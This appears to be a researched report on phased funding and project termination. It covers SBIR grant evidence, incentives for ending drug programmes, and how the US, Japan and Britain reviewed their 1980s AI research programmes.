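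NASA's Innovative Advanced Concepts programme, which funds early studies of unusual space technologies, also holds a new competition for each phase. Recent awards have been up to $175,000 for nine months in the first phase and up to $600,000 for two years in the second. The Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges Explorations, which began in 2008, gave global health researchers $100,000 based on a two-page application. Successful grantees could then seek up to $1 million more. Because the first application required so little evidence, the foundation had to do most of its selecting when it awarded the second grants.

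### What a pass rate leaves out

In its original form, from 1998 to 2007, NASA's programme made 126 first awards and 42 second awards, so a third of projects continued. The Department of Energy made 257 Phase I awards and 111 Phase II awards in 2012, or 43 Phase II awards for every 100 in Phase I, according to Howell (2019) in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy’s Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*.

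The Energy Department's figure makes Phase II selection look stricter than it was, because Howell found that 37% of Phase I winners never applied for Phase II. If 63 of every 100 applied and 43 won, about two thirds of applicants were successful. This is a rough estimate, since most of the 2012 Phase II winners had received their first awards earlier, but it suggests that many projects ended without an official rejecting them.

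A high pass rate can mean that reviewers approve almost anything, or that the funder chose good projects to begin with. Two funders could each start 100 projects and continue 80, even if the first chose well and has reviewers who can usually recognise a bad project, while the second chose less well and has reviewers who cannot tell good projects from bad.

| | Good selection, working gate | Poor selection, weak gate |
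|---|---|---|
| Good projects at the start | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Good projects among those continued | 76 of 80 (95%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Good projects among those stopped | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The pass rate is 80% in both cases. Telling them apart would require knowing how the stopped projects would have turned out. A funder could follow the stopped projects that get funding elsewhere, but those are probably the better ones. Randomly continuing a few of the projects that narrowly failed would give a fairer comparison.

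Scientists and staff may also have agreed on milestones that almost any project would meet. A funder could check this by asking outside experts to rate how hard the milestones are before work starts, and by recording how often staff later relax them. It could also count the projects that missed a milestone and continued anyway.

NIAID commissioned an evaluation of R21/R33 awards in two of its programmes, on AIDS vaccines and on microbicides to prevent infection. Walton, Taylor and colleagues report in *Process and Outcome Evaluation of Two Phased Innovation Award Programs* that the awards met the programmes' goals and gave staff a way to assess progress. The institute's AIDS division then added go/no-go milestones to other grants. But the evaluation relied heavily on what grant recipients and officials said about the awards. Walton and colleagues acknowledge that suitable comparison groups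 were hard to find and that the research was too recent to judge its long-term results. The evaluation is therefore better evidence that recipients and officials found the system workable than that the system stopped the right projects.

### Energy companies on either side of a cutoff

The best evidence on what each phase achieves comes from the Department of Energy's small-business grants. In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) compared companies that narrowly won a Phase I grant with those that narrowly missed one.

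The department holds separate competitions on narrow topics, such as solar-powered desalination. Officials rank the applicants in each one without knowing how many awards there will be, and a separate office then sets the number. The average competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 awards. A company ranked third might win in one competition and lose in another only because the office funded three projects in the first and two in the second. The lowest-ranked winners and the highest-ranked losers should therefore be similar, apart from the grant.

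Howell used rankings from 1995 to 2013 and found no sudden difference at the cutoff in the companies' age, location or earlier patents. This makes it much less likely that the grants appeared to work only because better companies won them. It does not prove that the companies on either side of the cutoff were equivalent, because officials knew more about the applicants than Howell did.

*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), the working-paper version, reports that a Phase I grant raised a company's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10% to 19%. More than two thirds of the effect came within two years. The share of companies that earned revenue rose from 52% to 63%. In the 2019 report, winners' patents received about 2.5 times as many citations, and winners had about 19% more employees than they would otherwise have had.

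The officials' rankings, however, did not predict which companies would do well once Howell accounted for who had won. This supports the case for a cheap test, as does the poor record of venture capitalists' first impressions.

The rankings contained little information about quality, so investors had little reason to treat an award as a sign of it. Howell thinks the grants attracted investors because the money paid for prototypes and other early tests. One winner, Oscilla Power, was developing a way to generate electricity from ocean waves. It received a Phase I grant in May 2011 to test its equipment and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive told Howell that the test results had helped and that the award itself carried no weight as an endorsement.

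### Why Phase II achieved less

Phase II grants were more than six times as large as Phase I grants but seemed to do much less. Howell found that they roughly doubled citations to a company's patents, but this effect shrank and lost statistical significance when the analysis included companies that had won before. The grants had no significant effect on employment, pay or revenue. Their effect on venture capital was tiny or negative, though Howell cautions that this estimate is imprecise.

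The evidence on Phase II is weaker than the evidence on Phase I. Too few companies applied in each competition for a comparison around the cutoff, so Howell compared all the winners with all the losers. If officials chose the stronger applicants, this comparison should have made Phase II look better than it was, which makes the poor results more striking. But some of the estimates are imprecise. For employment, the 95% range runs from a fall of about 25% to a rise of about 60%, so Phase II may have helped as much as Phase I. For revenue, the range runs from a fall of 20% to a rise of 4%, which is harder to reconcile with the 15% gain from Phase I.

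Many of the most promising companies had also left by then. Of the Phase I winners that did not apply for Phase II, 19% had raised venture capital within two years of their first award, compared with 8% of those that did apply. Some of the non-applicants had become ineligible because outside investors owned more than half of the company. Others had changed their business strategy, or raised private money and no longer thought the paperwork worthwhile. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of her research, Howell blames the eligibility rules for driving away the companies that had done best.

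Other companies may have decided not to apply because their idea had failed in Phase I. That is a good result for a funder worried about escalation, since the founders ended the project themselves and no official had to admit a mistake. Howell heard this reason in interviews and could not say how many companies it was true of.

Phase II may work better in other fields. Toole and Czarnitzki (2005), in *Biomedical Academic Entrepreneurship Through the SBIR Program*, found that companies that completed an NIH Phase II award were more likely to receive venture capital afterwards, which they took to mean that investors treat the award as a sign of quality. Companies that complete Phase II have also survived longer and probably had better projects, so this is not good evidence that the money caused the later investment. Still, nine months of work may reveal less about a possible drug than about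 a new sensor, which would leave more to test in Phase II.

### Should more money go to later phases?

Howell's working paper recommended moving money from Phase II to Phase I. The 2019 report illustrates this with 2012, when the department spent $38 million on Phase I and $112 million on Phase II. Moving all the Phase II money would have paid for about 750 more Phase I grants and, by Howell's estimate, multiplied the programme's effect on patent citations by about 2.5.

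That estimate is based on 1.4 citations per Phase I grant and 2 per Phase II grant. These numbers appear to be ratios from the statistical models, which would mean that Phase I winners had 1.4 times as many citations as they would have had without the grant, and Phase II winners twice as many. Howell gives averages of 12 citations for the Phase I comparison and 20 for Phase II. If we use these as rough baselines, the ratios imply about 5 extra citations per Phase I grant and 20 per Phase II grant. Moving the money would then raise the programme's effect by only about 40%. With Howell's main estimate for Phase I, a ratio of 2.5, the effect would be about 2.6 times as large. Phase I produces more citations per dollar in both cases, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

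Howell attaches several caveats to the example and does not recommend such a complete shift. Companies may apply for Phase I partly because they hope for Phase II. Phase II winners may also be busy bringing a product to market, which patents do not measure. If the 2012 competitions were of average size, the department would have had to fund about six in ten applicants instead of fewer than two in ten. The comparison around the cutoff is a poor guide to companies ranked so far below it, even though rank did not predict success among those Howell studied.

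The public may also benefit from work that does little for the company. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* found that for every patent produced by Energy Department grant recipients, other inventors produced three more because of knowledge gained from the funded work. A Phase II project could therefore be worth funding even if the company never grows, though the same is true of Phase I.

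Cutting later phases makes the most sense when someone else will fund the projects that pass Phase I. Many of the best energy companies could turn to venture capitalists. In a field without private investors, many sound projects might end after Phase I.

How a funder chooses projects may matter as much as how it splits the money into phases. Howell and colleagues compared two kinds of competition in the US Air Force's part of SBIR, both within the same phased programme. Some had tightly specified topics, while others were open, letting companies propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Winning an open competition made a company more likely to raise venture capital, obtain patents and see the military adopt its technology, but winning a tightly specified one had no measurable effect on any of these.

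Phases also do little to stop a funder from supporting the same company indefinitely. After one project ends, a company can win a new Phase I award for another. Officials call companies that rely on these awards "SBIR mills". In the Energy Department's data, seven companies had each applied more than 50 times. The effect of a new award on a company's patent citations fell by about 20% with each award it had already won.

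Congress has addressed this in a law that renewed SBIR until September 2031. From the 2027 fiscal year, agencies must limit how many proposals a company can submit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). SBIR's legal authority had lapsed for six months before the president signed the law in April 2026, so some companies that had done well in Phase I may have had to wait for money for reasons unrelated to their work.

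The same law creates awards of up to $30 million for companies that have already won a Phase II grant, which seems to go against Howell's advice. But a company must match the award dollar for dollar with new private capital or with federal money from outside SBIR and its sister programme. A private match means that someone risking their own money also thinks the project is worth continuing, whereas a match from another agency is a weaker check. The shift towards later phases is also small so far. Large agencies may spend up to 0.5% of their SBIR funds on these awards. In 2022 that would have been at most $22 million across the whole government, which is less than one maximum-size award.

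## Does it work to reward people for ending projects early?

A phased grant gives the funder a chance to stop, but the researchers still want the next phase, and they usually know more than the funder about whether their project deserves it. To change this incentive, some companies have stopped paying staff to move projects forward, or started rewarding them for ending weak ones.

Most of the evidence comes from drug development, where trials are expensive, most drugs fail, and a late failure costs far more than an early one. Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, cite the average cost of each trial phase, along with success rates for 9,704 projects between 2011 and 2020.

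| Phase | Average cost | Drugs that pass | Total spent on a drug that fails here |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $30 million | 52% | $30 million |
| II | $70 million | 29% | $100 million |
| III | $310 million | 58% | $410 million |

Regulators approve 91% of the drugs that get through all three, so about 8% of those that start trials reach the market.

After Phase I, an average drug has a 15% chance of approval and will need about $160 million more in trials, allowing for the chance that it fails in Phase II. Ignoring delays and other costs, the company should continue if an approved drug would be worth more than about $1.04 billion. If a drug has half the usual chance of passing Phase II, approval would have to be worth about $1.5 billion. A company that expects $1.2 billion should continue with the average drug and stop the weak one, but the project team may be the only people who can tell whether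 their drug is average or weak.

### Seeking progress or seeking the truth

Dennis Lendrem, who wrote *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (2015) with Peck and others, distinguishes seeking progression, which means getting a drug into the next phase, from seeking the truth about whether it works. In The Medicine Maker's *Accepting R&D Failure*, he recalls a 1990 meeting about whether to apply for permission to test a drug in people. The data looked poor. Some attendees opposed another toxicity study because it would delay the application and might produce more bad news. Lendrem thought the company should either run the study or drop the drug, even if it then missed its quota of applications for the year.

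Someone seeking the truth would run the study because it could bring bad news. But a manager with a quota to fill gets credit for the application immediately, while the drug may not fail for years. DrugBaron, a commentator on drug investment, notes that staff at large companies change projects every couple of years, so someone else is often in charge by then. Peck and colleagues observe that if the original team is still there, its members "may be praised for their perseverance". In the reputation models, managers continue a project to hide a mistake, but here they can benefit from continuing even if nobody would blame them for stopping.

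Lendrem also blames the industry's efforts to develop drugs faster. Between 1990 and 2010, companies halved the time it took to develop a successful drug by running tasks in parallel, so they had spent more on each failed drug by the time they learned it had failed. Suppose a drug must pass two tests, each costing 10 million. One drug in five passes the first, and half of those pass the second. Running both tests at once costs 20 million per drug. Running the second only after a drug passes the first costs 12 million on average. A company with 20 million a year and plenty of equally good drugs to test would find a success every ten years on average with parallel tests and every six with sequential ones, even though each successful drug would take longer.

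McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues (2020) use this kind of reasoning in *Schrödinger's Pipeline and the Outsourcing of Pharmaceutical Innovation* to argue for "quick-kill" strategies, which add early opportunities to end a project. The argument is strongest when the company has other drugs worth testing.

### What bonuses for progress do

Companies have increasingly paid executives for advancing drugs, the practice Lendrem warned about. Da Rin and colleagues studied 42 of the largest drug companies and found that the share tying executives' variable pay to research goals rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. These goals typically determined about a quarter of the variable pay and often included moving a set number of drugs to the next phase. At Amgen in 2020, for example, advancing early drugs counted for 10% of executives' annual incentive.

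The researchers then examined 3,802 drug projects from 2006 to 2020, comparing drugs a company had developed itself with drugs it had licensed from others. They expected the bonuses to distort decisions mainly about a company's own drugs, because managers examine a drug closely before paying to license it. They also expected the distortion to be worst in Phase II, when the project team knows a lot that senior executives don't.

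Both predictions held. In Phase II, companies' own drugs did worse than licensed ones mainly at companies that paid bonuses for meeting research goals, and annual bonuses had more effect than long-term awards of shares. The gap between the two groups of drugs showed no clear trend before companies introduced the bonuses and widened afterwards, while the success of licensed drugs stayed roughly constant. Companies also kept about one extra project of their own going after four years and two after nine, compared with a median of six projects per company.

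Da Rin and colleagues counted a drug as successful in a phase if it moved to the next one. Managers with a bonus for progress have a reason to move drugs on to Phase III as well as into Phase II, which would raise the measured success rate in Phase II. That rate fell, which makes it more likely that weaker drugs were entering the phase. The Phase I results are harder to interpret. Some analyses suggest that companies' own drugs did relatively better there once bonuses were in place, but managers may have approved more of them for Phase II.

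The main weakness is that companies chose whether to introduce the bonuses, so a company might have changed its research strategy at the same time and asked its own scientists to try harder problems. The researchers reduced this risk by comparing projects within the same company and year, and by controlling for the disease and the type of molecule. They also found that companies picked licensed drugs with better prospects, but this advantage was no greater in Phase II at companies that paid the bonuses.

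McMeekin and colleagues doubt that buying drugs from smaller companies would solve the problem. A start-up with one drug is probably even more reluctant to stop, as Guedj and Scharfstein's results also suggest, and its investors gain by playing down the risks to a buyer. But Da Rin and colleagues found that licensed drugs were more than twice as likely to succeed overall, at 13.6% compared with 5.3%. Buyers may be able to avoid the worst drugs that start-ups offer, even if the start-ups themselves rarely stop.

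This is good evidence against paying managers to move projects forward, but it does not show what happens when a company pays them to end them early.

### What companies have tried

Eli Lilly gave early decisions about drugs to Chorus, a small, operationally independent unit that takes them from selection to the first clinical evidence that they work (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015, *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D*). Its staff run small trials meant to settle whether a drug deserves full development. They can move on to the next drug, so they don't depend on any one surviving.

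This is close to the approach that Peck and colleagues' distinction supports. But the published description comes from Lilly itself, and a fair test would require sending similar drugs to Chorus and to ordinary teams. Even if Chorus then did better, the cause could be cheaper trials, independent staff or both.

AstraZeneca has published more figures, in a 2014 review by Cook and colleagues of its project failures between 2005 and 2010. Of 28 projects that failed in Phase II because the drug was not effective enough, 5 had entered the phase on weak clinical evidence. Cook and colleagues suggested that counting projects had encouraged teams to move drugs forward to meet yearly goals. The company adopted the 5R framework, under which it checks whether a project has the right target in the body, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. It also tried to create a culture of "truth seeking",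 with more quantitative decisions.

In 2018, AstraZeneca reported that the share of its drugs progressing from candidate nomination to the end of Phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The second period is too short for many drugs to have completed every phase, so the 19% probably combines the results of different drugs at different phases. Some of these drugs would have entered trials before the reforms.

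The cause of the rise is also unclear. *Six decades of evidence*, a paper on why drugs fail, lists changes to how AstraZeneca chose targets, selected patients, measured doses and assessed safety. A company that chooses better drugs will succeed more often even if it is no quicker to stop bad ones. The reforms also followed an unusually poor period, after which some recovery was likely anyway.

Some of AstraZeneca's improvement may reflect changes across the industry, though a nearly fivefold rise is large. *The endless frontier*, an analysis of more than 50,000 projects between 1990 and 2017, found that failure rates had recently fallen in every phase of trials and that companies were taking less time to identify projects to end.

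A success rate can also rise because a company attempts fewer difficult projects. Suppose half of a company's drugs have familiar targets and succeed 20% of the time, while the other half have new targets and succeed 4% of the time. Dropping the second half would raise the company's overall rate from 12% to 20% without any improvement in judgement. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) raised this concern about AstraZeneca, whose figures covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug. Across the industry, however, recent successes increasingly used new mechanisms, according to *The endless frontier*, so a shift to familiar biology is unlikely to explain the wider improvement.

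The number of drugs matters as well as the success rate. A company that nominates 100 candidates at a 4% success rate gets four drugs, and so does one that nominates 21 at 19%. The second company has saved a lot of money, but patients get no additional medicines unless it spends the savings on further research.

Merck and X, Alphabet's laboratory for ambitious technologies, have rewarded people for ending projects. In the 2000s, the business press reported that Merck's research chief, Peter Kim, was promising stock options to scientists who abandoned losing projects. Astro Teller, who runs X, has said that it paid bonuses to everyone on teams that ended their own projects. Neither account shows whether the rewards led people to end projects sooner or to end the right ones.

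Companies also have reasons to make their decisions look good. *Why CEOs need advanced education and training for optimizing decisions* argues that drug companies keep the reasons for success confidential and, to protect their image, obscure the reasons for failure. A company can more easily publish an account of a bold decision to stop than one of a good drug it abandoned.

### A study of 842 molecules

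A 2013 study by researchers at the Boston Consulting Group, which compared drugs from more than 400 companies, is often cited as evidence that companies should stop more projects early. It covered 842 molecules, of which 637 had failed in Phase II or later and 205 had won approval. According to Disruptor League's *The Terminator Effect*, the researchers tested 18 attributes, and a high rate of termination before or during Phase I correlated most strongly with success.

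EFPIA's *R&D productivity* (2014) reports that publications and patents per dollar of research spending predicted success, as did having a long-serving head of research, but company size did not. The researchers interpreted these results as signs of scientific skill and good judgement. The chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in The Scientist, objected that this reasoning can easily become circular if we infer a company's good judgement from the success of its drugs and then use that judgement to explain their success.

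The correlation could also arise because the sample left out drugs that companies had stopped early. Suppose two companies each begin with 100 drugs, 20 of which would win approval if the company continued developing them.

| | Stops few drugs early | Stops many drugs early |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs stopped before Phase II | 20, including 2 good ones | 60, including 8 good ones |
| Drugs that continue | 80 | 40 |
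| Approved drugs | 18 | 12 |
| Success rate after early stopping | 22.5% | 30% |

The company that stops more drugs has a higher success rate but produces six fewer medicines. If its rival's bad drugs all fail in Phase II, the rival spends an extra $4.7 billion on trials at the average costs above, or about $780 million for each additional medicine. The rival made the better choice if an approved drug is worth more than that, so we can't judge which company did better from success rates alone.

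Successful companies might also stop more drugs because they have better ones to fund, and something similar might be true of successful venture capital firms. If so, a company with few good drugs would not improve its prospects by stopping drugs at the same rate. Skilled scientists might also both discover better drugs and recognise bad ones sooner. To find out whether stopping more drugs helps, a researcher would need to change how readily similar companies stop them, then count the successful drugs they lose as well as the money they save.

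### When rewards for stopping go too far

A company can make stopping less painful without paying a bonus for it. In the earlier example based on Guedj and Scharfstein's argument, managers who would lose the equivalent of 5 million if the project ended run a trial at any chance of success above 15%, although the company needs 20%. Guaranteeing them equally good work elsewhere brings their threshold back to 20%. If the company also pays them a stopping bonus that they value at 5 million, they will run the trial only above 25%, and will abandon drugs with a 20% to 25% chance of success that the company should have tested.

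A bonus can also encourage people to propose projects they expect to end early. Suppose a promising project takes a year and has a 10% chance of earning its team 100,000. If it fails, the team gets a bonus of 20,000 for ending it. A hopeless project takes only six months to end, so a team could collect the bonus twice a year. The team would then earn 40,000 a year from hopeless projects, compared with an average of 28,000 from promising ones. Promising projects pay better only if the bonus is below about 9,000. The company could instead have someone outside the team decide which projects may start, but that person would need to recognise hopeless ones.

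DrugBaron proposes rewarding the quality of the test rather than the decision to stop. Under this proposal, a failure is acceptable if the team showed quickly and cheaply that the drug lacked the hoped-for properties, but not if a badly designed trial left the team unable to tell whether the drug worked. Researchers at Pfizer found in 2012 that many of the company's failed programmes had this second problem. The teams did not know whether the drug had failed to act on its target in the body or the target was irrelevant to the disease. However, DrugBaron concedes that the two kinds of failure are hard to tell apart, because scientists can usually find a biological explanation for a failure caused by poor work.

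Under this approach, a company would also value what others can learn from a failure. *Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure* argues that the most valuable product of clinical research is information about diseases and how drugs act on them, and that only studies in people can confirm or discredit a new theory. A company that ends a drug after ambiguous animal results may save the cost of a trial but leave the theory untested for everyone else. Society therefore has another reason to want some trials that a company would rather not pay for.

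DrugBaron also recommends bonuses for passing milestones, which seems to conflict with Da Rin and colleagues' findings. Under the proposal, each person would work on only one project, so anyone who stayed with a hopeless drug would miss the chance to earn a bonus on a better one. Someone else would make the final decision to continue. If the team made that decision itself, it would have the same reason to exaggerate its results as any manager with a quota.

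### Keeping people willing to start again

A company that gets people to end projects readily still needs them to work hard on the next one, even though they know it will probably end too. Fetzer (2021), in *The Persistence Dilemma in Long-Duration Creative Projects*, used interviews, observation and regular surveys to study how people manage this at three start-ups and one established research organisation. At the start-ups, leaders helped people turn their mixed feelings into commitment to the company's main project. The established organisation treated persisting with projects and abandoning them as equally necessary. Its teams had formal reviews and a practice of failing fast and moving on, but also some flexibility within each project.

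People in the four organisations Fetzer studied still felt the highs and lows of decisions to continue or stop projects. They found motivation in their daily work and in a broader purpose that did not depend on any one project. A sample of four cannot show how common this is, and Fetzer did not set out to test whether the organisations stopped the right projects. But the study suggests that people can accept frequent endings without a special payment if they have other worthwhile work to go to.

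A small drug company usually has no other project to offer developers when theirs ends. Index Ventures, a venture capital firm, tried to solve this by supporting drug developers whose project had failed until they could join another. In 2012, DrugBaron described the arrangement as an experiment that had not yet produced results.

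## How did governments decide whether to continue their AI programmes in the 1980s?

In the early 1980s, Japan, the United States and Britain each began a large public research programme on artificial intelligence and the computers to run it. Japan started first, with the Fifth Generation project, and fear of Japanese competition helped win support for the other two. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, ran the American programme, Strategic Computing. The British programme was called the Alvey Programme, after John Alvey, who chaired the committee that proposed it.

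| | Strategic Computing | Fifth Generation | Alvey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1983–1993 | 1982–1992 | 1983–1988 |
| Goal | Machine intelligence, with military uses | Parallel computers that reason from stored knowledge | A more competitive British computer industry |
| Budget | About $1 billion | 54.15 billion yen (about $417 million) | £350 million |
| Points for review | Yearly budgets and contract phases | The end of each of three phases | The end of the five years |
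| What was known by then | Good demonstrations, weak general methods | Working prototypes, but much faster ordinary computers | Research still under way, final evaluation years off |
| Who decided | DARPA managers, within budgets from Congress | Japan's trade and industry ministry | British ministers |
| What followed | A shift to high-performance computing | A short project to move the software to ordinary computers | European research and a smaller national scheme |

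*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) gives the fullest account of the American programme. DARPA commissioned the history and later withdrew its funding. Roland and Shiman never had complete access to the agency's records, but they found many of the missing documents in the attics and garages of former staff.

### A vehicle that passed its tests

DARPA built its plan around three military systems: an assistant for pilots, a planning aid for naval commanders, and a self-driving army vehicle called the Autonomous Land Vehicle. Other contractors would meanwhile develop the computer vision and faster computers these systems needed. But DARPA signed many of those contracts late, so the vehicle's builders had to start with technology they could already buy.

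In August 1984, DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta $10.6 million for 42 months of work on a self-driving vehicle, with an option to spend $6 million on a further two years. The vehicle had to drive a set course at a set speed on fixed dates. Clinton Kelly, who oversaw the project at DARPA, asked vision researchers what targets were reasonable and then raised them by about 20%. The researchers objected, and he settled for targets that they still thought were too hard.

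The vehicle still met its targets. In May 1985 it followed a road for a kilometre at walking pace, and in November 1987 it averaged 14 kilometres an hour while steering around plastic bins. Someone who saw only these demonstrations would have had good reason to continue the programme.

The engineers knew that their vision system behaved differently from one day to the next, because shadows, dirt and low sun glinting off pebbles in the tarmac confused it. One method of finding the road worked only on flat ground, and another could handle hills but not curves. Kelly had made the vehicle the programme's showpiece and invited reporters to watch, so Martin Marietta could not risk a public failure. Its engineers ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration and chose methods that would work on that course. They had little time to try university researchers' riskier ideas, although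 DARPA had also intended the vehicle for that.

The day after the November 1987 demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and outside researchers visited the site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University praised the engineers but called the work "too much demo-driven". On the panel's advice, DARPA dropped the remaining targets and kept the vehicle only as a test bed for other researchers. Running the test bed would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year, plus another $2 million for related projects. Few researchers wanted to use it, and the army had shown little interest. DARPA cancelled the vehicle in April 1988, a few days after Kelly left the agency.

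This is weak evidence of escalation. DARPA stopped development near the end of the first contract phase, a natural point to stop, and gave up on the test bed within weeks of the second phase starting. A stronger criticism is that its targets were a poor test of whether the vehicle could handle an unfamiliar road. If DARPA had tested that in 1986, it might have stopped a year sooner.

The timing of the cancellation also fits the idea that projects end more easily once their champion has gone. But Kelly's departure coincided with other changes. DARPA had a new director, and a sceptic had taken over the office responsible for most of the programme. The panel also had some stake in the outcome, because Kanade's university was developing a rival vehicle with DARPA money.

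### Jacob Schwartz's cuts

Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University who became head of DARPA's Information Science and Technology Office in late 1987, was sceptical of the agency's AI programme. He thought his predecessors had behaved like swimmers, who choose a destination and struggle towards it whatever the current. He preferred to wait, like a surfer, for a wave, meaning a technology already advancing quickly enough for DARPA's modest budget to make a difference.

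Schwartz accepted that artificial intelligence was possible in principle, but he thought the existing methods would not work on larger problems and that more money would not produce the missing ideas. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon. In terms of the continuation rule, he thought *p* was so low for these methods that even a huge potential payoff could not justify funding them. His office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

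Schwartz cut expert systems especially hard. These programs apply rules collected from human specialists, and DARPA had hoped to produce a general version that could be adapted to almost any task. By 1986 Saul Amarel, Schwartz's predecessor, already doubted that this would work. Spending on expert systems nevertheless rose from $3.6 million in 1986 to $5.2 million in 1988, before Schwartz reduced it to $3 million by 1990. The rise does not seem to have been escalation, because Amarel was moving the work from general tools to systems for particular tasks, which was a reasonable response to his doubts.

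Schwartz's own judgement is open to question. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon showed him figures on three years of progress in speech, navigation and language, he told them that he saw no new ideas. One of them concluded that the group would have failed whatever it had presented. Schwartz also moved money into parallel computers, in which many processors work on a problem at once. He had helped to design one himself and had applied to DARPA for money to develop it, so he may have brought commitments of his own to the job even if he was free of his predecessor's.

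But he gave more money to some of the projects he had inherited, including speech recognition, where researchers were developing standard tests, and Carnegie Mellon's vehicle. He also began funding work on neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. He did not judge every project on its results alone. According to Roland and Shiman, Kanade's prestige helps to explain the money for the vehicle.

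### How the goal changed

By 1989, Strategic Computing had no prospect of producing the general machine intelligence that DARPA had promised, and Congress was asking for results. Stephen Squires, who ran the work on parallel computers, wrote a plan for a second phase. It kept the original diagrams but moved machine intelligence from its own level into a broader category called software. The new goal was computing power, and Squires wanted a machine that could carry out a trillion operations a second.

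DARPA largely gave up the programme's original goal without declaring the investment a loss. It never released the plan or formally explained to Congress what had happened to the goal. Craig Fields, by then the agency's director, quietly redirected the programme, which saved many of its projects and most of its funding. The work later became part of a government-wide effort in high-performance computing.

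The later spending was escalation if the new aim would not have deserved the money as a fresh proposal. Companies were already selling parallel computers that DARPA had helped to develop, and the government's wider programme eventually reached Squires's target. However, the new machines were hard to program, and Thinking Machines, which made the best-known one, later stopped making hardware. The case for continuing was still strong enough to put to Congress openly. Instead, DARPA changed the goal quietly, which denied Congress the chance to compare parallel computing with other uses of the money.

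### What the American cuts may have lost

Some American projects ended for reasons that had little to do with their merits. The administration asked Congress for $142 million for Strategic Computing in 1986, but deficit cuts left DARPA with $104 million for the programme. The managers of the AI projects cut each project's budget by a similar amount. Squires instead ended some projects so that the most advanced could continue at nearly full strength. The projects he ended included two experimental parallel computers at Columbia University.

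Equal cuts are easier on a manager, who does not have to tell anyone that their project is the worst. But they can waste money if a project needs a minimum amount to achieve anything. Squires's method avoids that waste, but a mistake does more harm because it ends the whole project. Nobody can say whether Columbia's machines would have justified further funding.

DARPA ended one land vehicle but continued its research on driverless vehicles, so the loss may be smaller than it looks now that several companies run driverless cars. In 1985 Carnegie Mellon had offered to build two vans for less than $1.2 million, about a quarter of what Martin Marietta's test bed and its related projects would have cost each year. The university built one, which carried its computers and graduate students, and kept improving the design. Its second vehicle used neural networks and reached 62 miles an hour on the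 highway. In the early 1990s DARPA began a new programme of driverless vehicles, this time with money and support from the army.

Cancelling the larger vehicle was probably right because such a cheap alternative was available, even though driverless vehicles later proved viable. Using today's driverless cars as proof that the cancellation was a mistake would repeat the error of judging persistence by its successes.

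The case for expert systems is less certain. One planning program, DART, helped the US military organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report a claim that it alone repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI under Strategic Computing. They give no calculation, and the claim favours the people who spent the money. DART was also built for a particular task, so its success supports Amarel's change of direction better than it supports the general tools that Schwartz cut.

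*ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that it was too early to achieve many of the programme's goals. If so, a backer could have been right to stop in 1988 and start again later, once computers were faster.

### Japan's commitment to logic

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) planned the Fifth Generation project for ten years, in phases of three, four and three years. Computer manufacturers lent engineers to a central institute, ICOT, which would develop the basic techniques, then the main parts, and finally a complete prototype. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the staff at about 100 young engineers.

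ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes the central task as drawing logical conclusions from stored knowledge. The institute chose logic programming for this task, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, given a rule defining grandparents and the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, the computer can work out that Ann is Carl's grandmother. ICOT also designed special computers to run such programs, at first with one processor and later with many.

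Special hardware made sense in 1982 because ordinary computers ran logic programs slowly. The case for it weakened as mass-produced processors improved and researchers elsewhere moved to general-purpose workstations. ICOT still built special parallel machines in its final phase.

DARPA faced the same problem and adapted more easily. It had bought its researchers special computers for LISP, then the main American programming language for AI, just as the field was turning to workstations, but soon changed what it bought. It also paid for improvements to the Connection Machine, a parallel computer first intended for AI, so that scientists could use it for numerical work. DARPA had spread its money over many contractors and designs, so it could drop one without endangering the rest. In Japan, the language, machines and software depended on one another, and abandoning the hardware late would have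 meant redesigning much of the project. This gave Japan a reason to keep the hardware besides reluctance to waste past effort.

The special machines also made it harder to discover whether the whole approach was useful to anyone outside ICOT. According to *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, an evaluation from the end of the project, the machines prevented most outside researchers from using ICOT's software, so the institute missed early criticism that could have improved the software. ICOT gave some machines to other research organisations, but those organisations made little effective use of them.

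Other evaluators were more positive. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for showing that logic could guide the design of machines and software together, and for its large gains from parallel processing. These were real technical results, but they fell short of the original goal, which Shapiro (1992) found on rereading his own report from ten years earlier: complete systems for the major computer applications of the next decade. By 1992 the project was much easier to defend on scientific grounds than on commercial ones.

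The evaluators wrote these reports in June 1992, too late to help MITI decide whether to build the special machines. Some evaluators also had close ties to the project. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) says that he had visited ICOT and held a grant to work there. Such evaluators understood the research unusually well, but they were unlikely to question whether logic programming had been the right choice.

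The project ran for eleven years, only one more than MITI had planned, so its length alone does not show escalation. The special hardware is a better candidate, because by the end of the second phase, in the late 1980s, ICOT could have tested more of its ideas on commercial machines. Proving escalation would require evidence that MITI could see at the time that this was the better choice, after allowing for the cost of the redesign and for what engineers might learn from building the prototype.

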